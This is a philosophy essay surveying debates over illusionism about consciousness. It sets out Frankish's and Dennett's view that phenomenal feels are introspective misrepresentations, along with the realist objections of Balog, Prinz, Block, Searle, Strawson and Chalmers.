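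Frankish calls this physical property quasi-phenomenal redness. A quasi-phenomenal property is a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as a phenomenal one. It may be a jumble of brain properties with little in common except that introspection responds to them in the same way. But it is real, so the woman is not imagining something out of nothing.

In his interview with Sklutová, *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (2022), Frankish suggests what such a property might be. The sight of a tomato sets off expectations, associations and emotions, and he thinks humans evolved a capacity to monitor these reactions because it helped them tell one another how things affected them. The monitoring produces only a rough sketch. It lets a person recognise the experience and compare it with others, but doesn't reveal that they are recognising a pattern of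 reactions, so they take the pattern for a simple quality.

The sketch can't itself have a reddish feel, or the explanation would be circular. Frankish therefore defines someone as being under the illusion of perceiving a thing if she undergoes all the psychological effects that perceiving it would cause, such as beliefs, emotions and memories. Derk Pereboom expects realists to object that the illusion itself feels like something, and would answer that this apparent feeling is a further illusion. Frankish finds his answer coherent but doubts that illusionists need it.

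### The impossible triangle and other comparisons

Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory designed an ungainly object that looks like this triangle from only one angle. Humphrey thinks that a sensation is, similarly, a brain state that would look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seems to have impossible properties to the person who introspects it.

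The triangle also shows that a badly wrong representation can be useful. If you were picking out Gregory's objects from a pile of similar ones, the best test would be whether each one looked like a Penrose triangle. Similarly, a person could use "reddish feel" to keep track of a brain state she could not otherwise recognise. Humphrey goes further and argues that natural selection favoured the illusion because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive.

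Pereboom compares introspection with colour vision. Arguably, vision represents a tomato as having a redness that resembles our sensation of red, but physicists find no such property on its surface. If so, vision gets this wrong about every coloured object anyone has ever seen. Pereboom argues that introspection may likewise be wrong about every experience. He thinks this is harder to believe because we can check vision by moving around or using instruments, but have no such check on introspection. The comparison makes universal error conceivable, but, as with Dennett's use of Hume, once the quality has been moved from the object into the mind, there is nowhere further to move it.

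Georges Rey is more concerned with how the belief in feelings arises. He thinks we begin with a modest concept of pain that links our own sensory states to the way other people behave when hurt. When we reflect on these cases, we posit a single quality that causes the behaviour and that we are aware of when we are in pain ourselves. Rey also notes that we are as sure of other people's consciousness as we are of our own. We can't introspect their experiences, so introspection can't be the only source of our conviction. A realist can say that we know our own feelings directly and infer other people's, but then the inference would have to make us as certain as direct knowledge does.

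### How Dennett and Frankish differ

In 2015 Dennett was still complaining about readers who took him to be making the self-refuting claim that consciousness is an illusion. A year later he accepted the illusionist label in a commentary on Frankish's paper. Tufts University's *Publications* page lists his 2019 paper "Welcome to Strong Illusionism".

Frankish replied to Dennett's 2016 commentary, and to those of Prinz, Balog and others, in *Not Disillusioned* (2016). According to Frankish, Dennett argued that researchers should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of an illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially those that make few predictions. Dennett also warned against assuming that anyone could list the possible theories before doing detailed empirical work. Frankish accepted the warning and admitted that parts of his own paper may have suggested this was possible.

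Dennett's wording was often more provocative. In a 2018 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Galen Strawson quoted Dennett's remark about zombies: "They're not just possible, they're actual. We're all zombies." Dennett had added a footnote saying that it would be desperately dishonest to quote this out of context. Frankish, more carefully, accepts that we are zombies if a zombie is simply a creature without phenomenal properties. But people picture zombies as having no inner life, and Frankish denies that this describes us. He thinks having an inner life means being aware of one's own states in a way that makes them seem to have feels, and a zombie would be aware of its states in the same way.

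Dennett and Frankish may also differ in substance about where the illusion comes from. In a 1993 passage that Strawson quotes, Dennett called the idea of extra phenomenal properties "an artifact of bad theorizing". Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism" partly because it suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is only a theoretical mistake. He compares the illusion to a visual one, which persists after people learn the truth, and thinks evolution may have built it in. But he also says people need some "theoretical priming" before they believe in mental qualities. His considered view is that philosophers' qualia are a theory built on the caricature that introspection supplies. Since Dennett's user illusion is also such a caricature, the two probably differ mostly in emphasis.

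Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that there is any such illusion. An illusion should affect people reliably, but Mandik observes that most people outside philosophy departments find nothing inexplicable about their experiences. He also thinks that philosophers define "qualia" and "phenomenal property" only in terms of each other, which leaves the terms too unclear for anyone to deny that they apply. Frankish replies by comparing the illusion to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which most people misjudge the odds. People need some grasp of probability to get the puzzle wrong, yet they get it wrong systematically. The reply is fair, but Frankish thereby concedes that introspection alone doesn't produce the belief that illusionists want to explain.

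### Is an anomaly probably an illusion?

Frankish argues for strong illusionism from a general rule. If a property resists physical explanation, or if people can detect it only from a certain perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. Phenomenal redness seems to meet both conditions. Dualists use the same facts to argue that feelings aren't physical, but Frankish thinks the facts support illusionism at least as well.

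The rule applies only if the woman looking at the tomato can be wrong about the reddish feel, and Frankish argues that she can. Like Graziano, he thinks she could not believe or say anything about the feel unless her brain represented it. But representations can be wrong, and she can't use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. When scientists inspect her brain from outside, they find no reddish feel. Frankish concludes that if there is even a remote chance that we are mistaken about phenomenal consciousness, we should infer that we are.

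That conclusion is too quick, because a remote possibility is the best explanation only if the alternatives are even less likely. Real things are also sometimes hard to explain. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The extra shift was real, and Einstein's theory later explained it. But astronomers anywhere could measure the shift, whereas only the woman can detect her reddish feel by introspection. So the rule is more plausible for properties that meet both of Frankish's conditions than for those that meet only one. Realists who count feelings among the data won't accept the rule even if it is limited to properties that meet both.

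A physicalist has a simpler answer. Only the woman can introspect her brain state because her introspective mechanisms are connected only to her own brain. Other people might detect the same property with a scanner without realising that it is the reddish feel. In that case the feel would be real and compatible with physics. Frankish needs a separate argument against this answer.

### Diet qualia

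Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, had already tried to supply one. He used "classic qualia" for qualia in the traditional sense, which are supposed to have features such as being intrinsic and ineffable. Most physicalists reject these and say they believe only in the subjective feel of experience, which may turn out to have none of those features. Frankish called this milder version "diet qualia". He used "zero qualia" for properties that merely dispose people to judge that they have classic qualia. He later renamed these quasi-phenomenal properties.

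He then asked what diet qualia have that zero qualia lack. The natural answer is a feel, but he could not see what a feel would be if it were not intrinsic, ineffable and private. A physicalist might say instead that diet qualia only seem to have those features. If "seem" means that diet qualia dispose us to judge that they have them, they are zero qualia and the physicalist is a strong illusionist. If it means that the seeming also involves a feeling, the physicalist still has to explain that feeling in physical terms.

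Frankish thinks that many physicalist theories are already illusionist in practice. According to one, an experience has a feel because the brain perceives its own perceptual states. He grants that such a brain might well judge that its experiences had an intrinsic quality. But this would explain the judgment rather than the quality that the theory's supporters set out to explain.

One response is to define a feel only by example. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, argues that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is too simple to break into parts. He defines it as the most obvious feature that clear examples of conscious experiences share and that clear examples of other things lack. Frankish agrees that this picks out something real, and thinks theories of consciousness should try to explain it. But he points out that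 the shared feature might be quasi-phenomenal, so a strong illusionist can accept the definition.

Still, Schwitzgebel's point weakens the dilemma. Nobody can define red for a person who has never seen it, but we don't conclude that the word is empty. If the concept of a feel is simple in the same way, physicalists can believe in feels without saying what a feel consists of. They do need to explain how such a simple concept could refer to something as complicated as a brain process.

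### Concepts that contain feelings

Many of them answer with the phenomenal concept strategy, which Brian Loar first set out in 1990. According to Papineau, most contemporary materialists think we have special concepts for our own experiences, and that these concepts refer to material properties we can also refer to in ordinary scientific terms. Similarly, a person can know the morning star and the evening star without knowing that both are Venus. In a 2017 debate described in Philosophy Talk's *Dennett vs. Papineau on Consciousness*, Papineau complained that Dennett had not properly explained why people think their conscious thoughts go beyond the material world, and invited him to join "the materialist mainstream".

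The case of Venus isn't enough by itself, since anyone who learns a little astronomy stops being puzzled about it. People stay puzzled about feelings however much neuroscience they know. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, explains this by how the special concepts work. When you attend to your excitement and think "this feeling", she argues, the excitement is itself part of the thought and makes the thought refer to it. So you grasp excitement in terms of what it is like, not through anything you know about its causes or effects. Because the concept has no link to any scientific concept, no information about neurons could explain why excitement feels like *this*, even if excitement and the concept were both brain states.

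If Balog is right, physicalists can resist the zombie argument without giving up feelings. Dualists infer that zombies are possible because people can conceive of them. An illusionist can accept this inference, add that physicalism is true, and conclude that nobody has feelings. Balog rejects the inference because our special concepts would let us conceive of zombies even if they were impossible. She finds it odd that illusionists would rather doubt their own feelings than this metaphysical inference. Her criticism is a good one against illusionists who reason this way, but Frankish relies on the inference less directly, since he treats the conceivability of zombies as one piece of evidence among several.

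Chalmers objected to the strategy in 2007 by asking whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks these special concepts. If we can, physics doesn't explain the concepts. If we can't, a zombie would have them too, so they don't explain why our situation differs from a zombie's. Balog replies that the answer depends on how we describe the concepts. If we describe them as containing feelings, they explain our puzzlement, but we can't see how physics could account for them. If we describe them as patterns in the brain, physics can easily account for them, but they no longer explain our puzzlement. She thinks both descriptions refer to the same thing. By her own account, the strategy explains why there is a gap in our understanding but doesn't close it, and it leaves physicalists and dualists in a stalemate.

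She also thinks that the strategy refutes strong illusionism, because if my awareness of a feeling contains the feeling, I can't be aware of a feeling that doesn't exist. But an illusionist can accept that the awareness contains a brain state and still deny that the state has a felt quality. Frankish also doubts that containing something is enough to refer to it. A representation that contained iron filings wouldn't represent iron just because they were in it.

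His main objection is that the strategy explains at most why feelings might seem non-physical, not how they could be physical. He says we might have concepts of this kind for beliefs and feel no resistance to the idea that beliefs are physical. Balog herself gives a similar example, of yogis who can refer directly to their own brain states by thoughts that contain those states, but who find nothing special about the states because they have no feel. The yogis' concepts are as direct as ours, but they aren't puzzled. So the fact that a concept is direct and contains its object can't explain our puzzlement without the feeling. Balog accepts this and says that only an appeal to consciousness distinguishes us from the yogis. Her position is consistent, but her explanation already assumes that there are feelings.

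Another problem for illusionists, raised by Balog, is how anyone could have acquired the idea of a reddish feel if nothing has ever had one. People can form the idea of a unicorn by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the idea of a reddish feel doesn't seem to have parts. Frankish suspects the idea is less simple than it seems. It might combine a general notion of a private inner quality with an ability to recognise a particular brain state, as when a believer at a séance says "that kind of ectoplasm". People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but aren't distressed by them, which suggests to him that our ordinary concept of pain has an emotional part that theirs may lack. He admits that this only suggests what a theory might look like, and Balog calls it hand-waving.

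### Prinz on feelings as brain processes

Jesse Prinz thinks that both dualists and illusionists ask too much of physicalism. As Frankish reports his commentary, Prinz argues that scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them from first principles. If a brain process accounts for enough of what we know about experiences, we can reasonably conclude that the process is the experience, even if we remain somewhat puzzled.

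Frankish replies that a good identity claim makes things intelligible. The molecular structure of water helps explain why it boils and freezes as it does. He finds a theory "too partial" if it explains everything about experiences except their feel, which is what made them puzzling. Prinz could answer that part of this demand makes no sense. Biographers can show that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but they can't explain why he was, and nobody thinks anything is missing. If a feel just is a brain process, there may be no further question of why the process has it. But this answer helps only someone who already has good reason to believe that the two are identical.

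Prinz also thinks we know our feelings because the brain states involved are directly available to thought, without any further representation of them. We learn something about these states because they present the world in our own way, for instance by dividing the spectrum into distinct colours. Frankish replies that from access to a representation we learn only about what it represents. Someone who trusts a map with a border that doesn't exist will be wrong about the country, but won't have learned anything about the paper the map is printed on.

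Prinz argues that people learn words such as "pain" from examples. If the examples are brain states, the words refer to brain states, and feelings are real. Frankish agrees that we learn the words this way but thinks the words also acquire a descriptive meaning, which no brain state fits. Prinz also suspects that explaining the illusion would be as hard as explaining the feelings. Frankish thinks it would be easier, just as faking magic is easier than doing it.

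### Tartaglia's alternative

James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalism leads to illusionism and that there is no stable position in between. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia argues that we form the idea of phenomenal redness by contrasting it with anything physical. It is there only for the person seeing it, unlike a tomato's redness, which is there for everyone. He thinks trying to show that the ideas of the phenomenal and the physical are compatible is like trying to show that "square" and "circle" are two conceptions of one shape. He takes defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy to be saying that phenomenal concepts pick out their objects without telling us anything about them, and replies that such empty concepts would never have puzzled people. This is a stronger objection to Loar's version than to Balog's, since Balog insists that the concepts give us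 a substantial grasp of what they refer to.

Tartaglia, who once defended physicalist illusionism, is still an illusionist but now rejects physicalism. One of his reasons is that physicalist illusionists leave people with no evidence for their judgments about experience. If I close my eyes and judge that there is a vivid red patch, the illusionist can describe what in my brain caused the judgment, but nothing I am aware of justifies it. He also argues that people worked out the physical picture of the world from their experiences, so if those experiences are illusory, we should doubt the picture too. In the same way, historians would have to rethink ancient Egypt if a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology proved completely unreliable.

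Tartaglia illustrates his alternative with a dream. Someone who dreams about her brain can't find her experiences in the dreamed brain, because whatever is real about them belongs to the world where she lies asleep. He suggests that the reality of waking experience likewise belongs to something beyond the space and time that science describes. He thinks we can say nothing substantive about this reality except that it exists.

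Frankish does not see how this would help anyone understand consciousness. He also thinks Tartaglia exaggerates the damage. Someone who sees a red postbox may be right about the postbox and wrong only in thinking her experience has a reddish feel. Similarly, the book in Tartaglia's example might be accurate about Egypt and wrong only in its preface, where the writer describes how he came to write it, so historians could go on using the rest. This reply works as long as the illusionist can explain how vision tracks colours and shapes without feelings, and most physicalists expect science to do that anyway.

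### Is the quarrel only about words?

Weak and strong illusionists who are physicalists agree that the physical facts determine everything about the woman and her tomato. They might even agree about every neuron and about why she says what she says. So they may disagree only about the word "feel".

Some physicalists who keep feelings probably differ from strong illusionists mainly in the words they use. Frankish says that we could redefine phenomenal properties as quasi-phenomenal ones, much as people went on calling tomatoes red after they changed their minds about what colours are. He advises against it only because the old word encourages dualist thinking. When Martine Nida-Rümelin proposed to define her terms by pointing to examples such as pain and sadness, Frankish granted that the examples have a real feature in common and called the result "a very weak kind of realism". Humphrey dropped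 the word "illusionist" partly because he thought it was bad politics, and Frankish suspects that Humphrey's theory hasn't changed. In 2015 Dennett listed Prinz among the theorists whose views shared important features with his own.

In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa lists several ways philosophers explain the term "phenomenal consciousness", including the phrase "what it is like" and thought experiments about zombies. Frankish accepts that experiences are like something if this means only that we represent them to ourselves, but he denies that they have whatever a zombie is supposed to lack. Two people who learned the term in different ways could therefore seem to contradict each other when they agree.

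Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, divides phenomenal consciousness into a state that is subjectively like something for the person in it, and her awareness of that state. This distinction helps to separate verbal disputes from real ones. Some physicalists think a state is like something for her simply because she is aware of it in the right way. If they explain this awareness by its function, as Frankish does, their dispute with him is mainly verbal.

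Balog and Frankish disagree about more than words. Balog thinks a person who attends to her excitement grasps what it is really like, even though she can't tell that it is a brain state. Frankish thinks the person misdescribes a brain state to herself. He hopes that once neuroscience fully explains why people believe in feelings, we will no longer think there is anything else to explain. Balog expects the sense that something is missing to remain even then, because we would still have the concepts that produce it.

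## The objection that illusionism changes the subject

Balog and Frankish agree that feelings, if there are any, must be physical. Other philosophers have an objection to illusionism that doesn't depend on whether physicalism is true. They think illusionism explains something other than consciousness. Searle (1995) asked readers of *The Mystery of Consciousness*, his review of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*, to pinch the skin of their left forearms. The pinch sends nerve signals up the spine to the brain. A few hundred milliseconds later, the reader feels a mild pain and becomes disposed to say so if asked. Searle held that the feeling is the pain itself, while the signals cause it and the disposition results from it. He accused Dennett of keeping the signals and the disposition but denying the pain, and compared this to performing *Hamlet* without the prince.

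Dennett defended himself in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He thought consciousness would stay mysterious until someone showed that an obvious intuition about it was false. His candidate was the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we talk about "that feeling". Searle replied that Dennett's science of consciousness "changes the subject", because it only describes behaviour from the outside. He and other realists have supported this charge with several arguments, some much better than others.

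### Feeling and access

Ned Block gave the most precise version of the charge in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), which argued that people use the word "consciousness" for different things without noticing. Experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence similarly used one term, meaning roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. One source came out hotter than another when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but the order was reversed when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

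Block says he can't define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes his definition of access consciousness, on which a state is access conscious if having it makes its content available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. When the coffee drinker's brain registers bitterness, she can infer that someone used the wrong beans, push the cup away and complain. Block would count these abilities as access, which he distinguishes from the taste itself.

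Block used the distinction to point out a mistake in an argument about blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Some of them can reliably tell whether a line flashed there is vertical or horizontal if an experimenter makes them guess, but they don't use this information unprompted. In one well-known example, a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, although Block warns that such patients probably can't make out the shape of a glass. From such cases, several theorists inferred that the function of consciousness is to make information available for reasoning and action. Block objected that these patients lack both feeling and access in the blind area, so the example doesn't show what feeling contributes.

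Realists can use the same distinction to say clearly what Dennett leaves out. His theory describes how contents come to affect speech, memory and action, so it is a theory of access. Chalmers would count everything it explains among the easy problems. Thomas Nagel makes a related complaint in a 2017 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He grants that neural activity causes experience, but says he and Dennett disagree about what experience *is*. Physical concepts describe the world as it is in itself, whereas an experience has a character for the person who has it. Nagel concludes that neurons, or more basic physical things, must also have nonphysical properties.

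In a commentary on Block's paper, Dennett argued that Block had mistaken differences of degree for a difference in kind. Some contents are richer than others, and some have more influence on what a person then thinks and does. A blindsight patient gets very little information from the blind area and can do very little with it. If the information were as detailed as in normal sight, and the patient could use it as freely, Dennett saw no reason to say that a feeling would still be missing.

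Evidence from blindsight patients gives Dennett some support. Block reports an objection by the neuropsychologist Martha Farah, who pointed out that nobody has found a patient whose blindsight is as good as normal vision. If feeling were separate from information processing, one might expect some patients to lose the feeling but keep the full ability. Block answered that feeling might help to do the processing, as water does in a hydraulic computer, which fails without it even if an electrical computer could do the same calculations. This defence is reasonable, but blindsight still provides no example of full access without feeling.

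Feeling without access would be just as useful to Block, but it is hard to see how anyone could find it. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block proposed starting with cases in which people are completely confident about what they experience. Researchers would identify the kinds of neural state that underlie feeling in those cases, then look for the same kinds in parts of the brain whose contents people can't report. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, argues that the evidence Block cites doesn't support feeling without access and can be interpreted without separating the two. Also, in all the clear cases the person has access as well as feeling, so researchers can't tell from those cases alone whether access is part of what makes the states feel like anything.

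Change blindness makes separating feeling from access awkward for other realists. If the viewer's experience of the kitchen cabinet changed before she had access to the change, then, as Frankish points out, she is not an authority on her own experience. Block never claimed that people are infallible, so he can accept this. But Searle and others argue that we can't be wrong about whether we have feelings, and the more separate feeling is from access, the harder it is to explain how we could know this.

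Block's distinction shows that the *concept* of feeling differs from the concept of access, and illusionists can accept this. The concept of a ghost also differs from the concept of a draught, but a house with a draught needn't also have a ghost. The realist needs a reason to think that both concepts apply to something.

### What counts as data

Searle thought Dennett changed the subject because feelings are the data that a theory of consciousness has to explain. He considered the suggestion that scientists might show pains to be illusions, as they did with the setting of the sun. Astronomers used the rotation of the earth to explain why the sun appears to sink below the horizon, and they never denied that it appears to. Searle thought Dennett did deny the corresponding appearance, which is the feeling of pain.

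Dennett had called his own view of the data "heterophenomenology", meaning roughly the study of someone else's experience as that person describes it. A researcher records what people say and interprets it as a sincere account of how things seem to them. She uses this to describe each person's inner world as that person believes it to be. She stays neutral about whether the description is true, then looks for what in the brain and the surroundings would explain it.

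He compared the researcher to an anthropologist visiting a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. She can learn a great deal about Feenoman, such as what he looks like and what he did last week, by asking believers, without deciding whether he exists. A real man in the forest may do some of the good deeds that the tribe credits to the god, or nothing there may resemble him. Likewise, if the reader with the pinched arm reports a sharp, unpleasant quality, the researcher accepts that the reader believes in this quality and leaves open what causes the belief.

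Dennett told Searle that he hadn't invented this method, and that every scientist working on consciousness, including Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, already relied on it. Searle answered that neurologists use objective methods to study and treat pains whose existence they don't doubt. He thought Dennett had confused two meanings of "objective". In one sense, a claim is objective if its truth doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, like the claim that Van Gogh died in France. The claim that many people have back pain is objective in this sense, even though pains are subjective in the other sense, because they exist only when someone feels them. So the objectivity of science gives no reason to deny that pains are subjective.

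Searle is right about that, but heterophenomenology doesn't require anyone to deny it. A researcher who starts out neutral may end up believing what people tell her, as neurologists usually do with back pain. Because the method starts out neutral, it doesn't establish illusionism either. Dennett still has to show that the best explanation of what people say does not include the feelings they say they have.

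Some realists think neutrality already concedes too much. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, compares the study of consciousness with a survey about the meaning of life. The survey could reveal what people believe the meaning of life is and when they find their lives meaningful, but not what the meaning of life is. Love also asks what first-person reports are evidence of, if people's conviction that there is something more to seeing red isn't evidence that there is. For Dennett, they are evidence about the beliefs of the people who make them, an answer Love finds inadequate.

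Frankish tries to show that such reports can matter without being literally true. He imagines a woman, Lucy, leaving a performance of *King Lear* and saying that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional agony, not the actor's words and gestures, which weren't themselves heart-breaking. Her remark makes sense even though there was no real anguish on the stage. Frankish thinks that talk about how experiences feel works similarly, except that most people are like naive theatregoers who believe the action is real. The comparison explains how people can talk sensibly about something that doesn't exist. But a realist will point out that the play moved Lucy, and that her own feelings weren't part of the fiction.

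Phenomenologists object to Dennett's method for a different reason. They think first-person study can be rigorous, whereas Dennett once wrote that a first-person science of consciousness had "no methods, no data, no results, no future, no promise". *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* (Belt, 2020) sets out Dennett's reasons. One is that people are often wrong about their own experience. Many think they see in detail to the edges of their vision, but they can't identify a playing card held at arm's length to one side until they move it quite close to the centre. Another is that early introspective psychologists never settled whether people can think without mental images. Dennett also complained that phenomenologists work as "lone wolves", each studying only his own experience and assuming that everyone else's is the same.

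Belt replies that Husserl was well aware of such problems and that his method differs from ordinary introspection. A phenomenologist sets aside whether things exist as they appear and describes how they appear. She then varies the example in imagination to find which features an experience of that kind must have, and other people check the result. For instance, we see a cup from only one side at a time, yet we see it as having other sides. Anyone can test this claim, so Belt has a good answer to the complaint about lone wolves. But an illusionist could accept everything the phenomenologist says about cups, because a careful description of how things appear doesn't settle whether the appearance consists of anything more than the brain's representations.

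### Appearance and reality

Searle thought another argument ruled out any such doubt. Science can correct us about sunsets, he argued, because the appearance of a sunset is distinct from the movement of the earth. But with consciousness, he wrote, "the existence of the appearance is the reality". He accepted that people make mistakes about their experiences. Someone with a phantom limb, for example, feels a pain in a foot she no longer has, so she is wrong about where the pain is. But he thought that feeling a pain and having one are the same thing, so nobody could merely seem to feel a pain.

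Frankish replies by separating two senses of "seems". Suppose a man looking at a lawn seems to have an experience with a greenish feel. If the seeming is a feeling, he has a greenish experience, and Searle is trivially right. But "seems" could also mean that the man's brain represents him as having such an experience, so that he believes he is having one and says so. A representation can exist without the thing it represents, as a map can show a town that doesn't exist. Illusionists use "seems" only in this representational sense, so Searle's argument doesn't apply to them.

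In his reply to Dennett, Searle wrote, "If it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious." Nobody could disagree with this, because the word "consciously" puts the conclusion into the premise. An illusionist will ask how Searle knows that the seeming is conscious in his sense.

Realists can answer that a representation could not create the illusion of a greenish feel unless it felt greenish itself. Frankish denies this, but he has to say what else could create the illusion. Jesse Prinz argued that beliefs couldn't, because experience is much more detailed than belief. A person can see many shades of green without having a separate belief about each. Frankish answers that the brain's sensory representations are just as detailed, and that introspection could use their detail. The man might represent his experience as having "the phenomenal property with this kind of content",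 where the sensory representation supplies the content. Frankish calls his own suggestion hand-waving, but it does show that the choice isn't simply between beliefs and feelings.

Some on his own side are uncomfortable with the idea. Humphrey called it absurd to suppose that someone could experience a feel that doesn't exist, because the feel arises with its representation. Frankish suggests that Humphrey may mean only that the feel is real *for the person*, as part of the world her brain represents.

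Another version of Searle's argument starts from how we weaken our claims when challenged. A man who says there is a green patch on the wall may retreat to saying that there seems to be one. He can't retreat again and say that there only seems to seem to be one. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting a sincere and careful report of how things seem to someone. But he says that caution about the wall doesn't make the man an expert on his own mind. The man's authority may be like a storyteller's authority over a story, which nobody disputes because there are no independent facts to get wrong.

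Frankish also concedes that correctly representing a greenish feel is no different, for the person doing it, from incorrectly representing one. An illusionist can therefore say that the person could not tell from anything he notices whether the feel is real. But a realist can say that if the false representation is subjectively no different from the real thing, calling it an illusion does not change what has to be explained.

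### Strawson, Dennett and the zombies

Strawson and Dennett argued over the same point in The New York Review of Books in 2018. In his essay "The Consciousness Deniers", Strawson used "the Denial" for the claim that nobody has ever really had experiences such as pain. He wrote that most Deniers reject the label because they say consciousness exists, but that they use the word for something that excludes qualia. He then restated Searle's argument that any illusion of having conscious experience is already a conscious experience.

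Dennett answered that consciousness seems, to many people who think about it, to involve direct acquaintance with special properties. He denied saying that there merely seems to be conscious experience. He called the apparent acquaintance "a philosopher's illusion" and argued that, unless Strawson was somehow infallible, a person could be under this illusion without having the properties. He again recommended trying mundane explanations first, as one would after watching a magician saw a lady in half.

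The reply that the illusion is a mistaken theory about qualia avoids Strawson's objection, because holding such a theory is not the same as having qualia. However, it makes the illusion sound like an error that people make only when they reflect. Strawson's readers were more likely to be thinking of a toothache, which hurts whether or not they reflect on it. Dennett would say that the toothache is real and the theory of it is wrong. He and Strawson then disagree about whether "it hurts" is already part of the theory.

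In his response, Strawson quoted the remark that we are all zombies to try to show that Dennett's assurance that "of course, consciousness exists" was empty. He argued that a zombie has every informational and functional property that Dennett's theory covers, and so is fully conscious in Dennett's sense of the word. On this argument, when Dennett says that people are conscious, he credits them with nothing that a zombie lacks. Strawson also cited a 1993 paper in which Dennett endorsed the claim that two organisms exactly alike in behaviour must be exactly alike psychologically.

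Searle had read Dennett in the same way. Some critics thought that Dennett's theory couldn't distinguish people from zombies, and Dennett replied that a machine that behaved exactly like us would be conscious. Searle warned readers not to take this to mean that a sufficiently complex zombie would gain an inner life. On Searle's reading, Dennett thought that neither people nor machines had an inner life, and that there was "only complex zombiehood".

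Anyone who thinks that nobody has phenomenal properties has to accept, as Frankish does, that we are zombies in the technical sense. The context that Dennett's footnote asked readers to respect doesn't change this, but it does affect how they picture zombies. Chalmers says that in a zombie "all is dark inside", which suggests a person with blindsight for everything. But a person with blindsight can't report what is in the blind area, whereas a zombie can report and describe its own states just as well as we can.

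Frankish argues that people who picture a zombie as dark inside are really imagining a creature with a weaker capacity for introspection, which the definition of a zombie doesn't allow. He even holds that there is something it is like to be a zombie, in his representational sense of that phrase. He admits that many people think they can imagine a creature that represents its experiences just as we do and still has no inner life. He thinks they couldn't imagine this clearly if they knew everything about the creature's sensory states, their effects and its access to them. This is a prediction about what people could imagine if they had a finished theory, and nobody can test it yet.

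Strawson also thought that his argument had driven Dennett further into denial. In 1991 Dennett allowed that it really seems to people that they have qualia, but in 2007 he wrote that "there are no real seemings". His position may have changed less than this suggests. Dennett compared the qualia in our judgments to the characters in novels, and he could consistently say that people judge that they have qualia but that there is no event of seeming beyond the judgment. On that reading, though, Strawson was right that Dennett's "seems" never referred to anything felt.

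### The Moorean argument

Many people are surer that they are sometimes in pain than that any of these distinctions is sound. In 1939, the philosopher G. E. Moore appealed to the same kind of confidence to argue against scepticism. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external objects exist. Defenders of such arguments say we can be surer that our hands exist than that the sceptic's reasons for doubting it are good.

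Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, examines the argument against illusionism that Chalmers modelled on Moore's. It has two premises:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is correct, no one feels pain.

Therefore illusionism is false. Chalmers thinks the first premise is obviously true. He bases the second on the ordinary meaning of "feel pain", which he takes to refer to a conscious experience. He thinks illusionism is coherent but false.

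This style of reasoning is legitimate in general. If somebody shows you a long proof that one equals two, you can reasonably reject it before finding the mistake. A realist can treat the case for illusionism the same way. Each step may look plausible, but a person with a broken leg has better evidence that she is in pain than that all the steps are true.

François Kammerer, an illusionist, replies that Moore's method works against philosophers but not against science. The sun and the moon look the same size, and it once seemed obvious that two events either happen at the same time or don't, but astronomy and Einstein's theory of relativity showed that common sense was wrong. Since illusionism draws on science as well as philosophy, Kammerer thinks realists need a special, "super-Moorean" certainty about pain. Illusionists can then try to explain away people's sense that they have this certainty.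 If realists claim to be specially certain that they have it, illusionists can try to explain away that claim in the same way. Kammerer expects that after a few repetitions realists will have to give up appealing to common sense and rely on a controversial theory of how we know our own minds.

Loginov doubts that illusionism deserves the comparison with Einstein. The theories that overturned common sense in physics made specific predictions that observers later confirmed, and they shaped large research programmes. The arguments for illusionism rest more on simplicity and elegance, and it isn't clear that these favour illusionism. I think Loginov is right for now, but a detailed and well-tested theory of why people believe in feelings would strengthen Kammerer's case.

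Loginov himself objects to the second premise. Illusionists agree that people are in pain, in the sense that matters to a doctor or a friend. They deny that pain has the quality a zombie is supposed to lack. So Chalmers also needs the claim that pain always has this quality, and Loginov argues that common sense does not include that claim. By contrast, Moore relies on a claim everyone understands, that ordinary objects exist when nobody perceives them. If you put a kettle on the stove and leave the kitchen, you expect the water to keep heating.

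Loginov finds it much harder to give an everyday example involving the special quality of pain. Philosophy students need practice before they can use a term like "what-it-is-likeness" correctly. If a doctor asks what a pain feels like, the patient may say it is like something pricking her from the inside. An illusionist can explain this comparison in terms of functions. If she insists instead that the pain feels like *this*, she may be pointing to something no comparison captures, but Loginov thinks she is no longer using ordinary language in an ordinary way.

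Loginov sets realists too strict a test. Even the cook's belief about the kettle can be interpreted differently, as a belief only that he would find it on the stove if he went back. Loginov rejects this interpretation because it isn't what the cook believes when he leaves the kitchen. A patient could reject the functional interpretation of "it hurts" for the same reason. Trouble with a technical term also doesn't show that people lack the corresponding belief. Children use the subjects of sentences correctly for years before a teacher explains what a grammatical subject is. Loginov does accept that what people ordinarily mean by "pain" is partly an empirical question, which linguists could help to answer.

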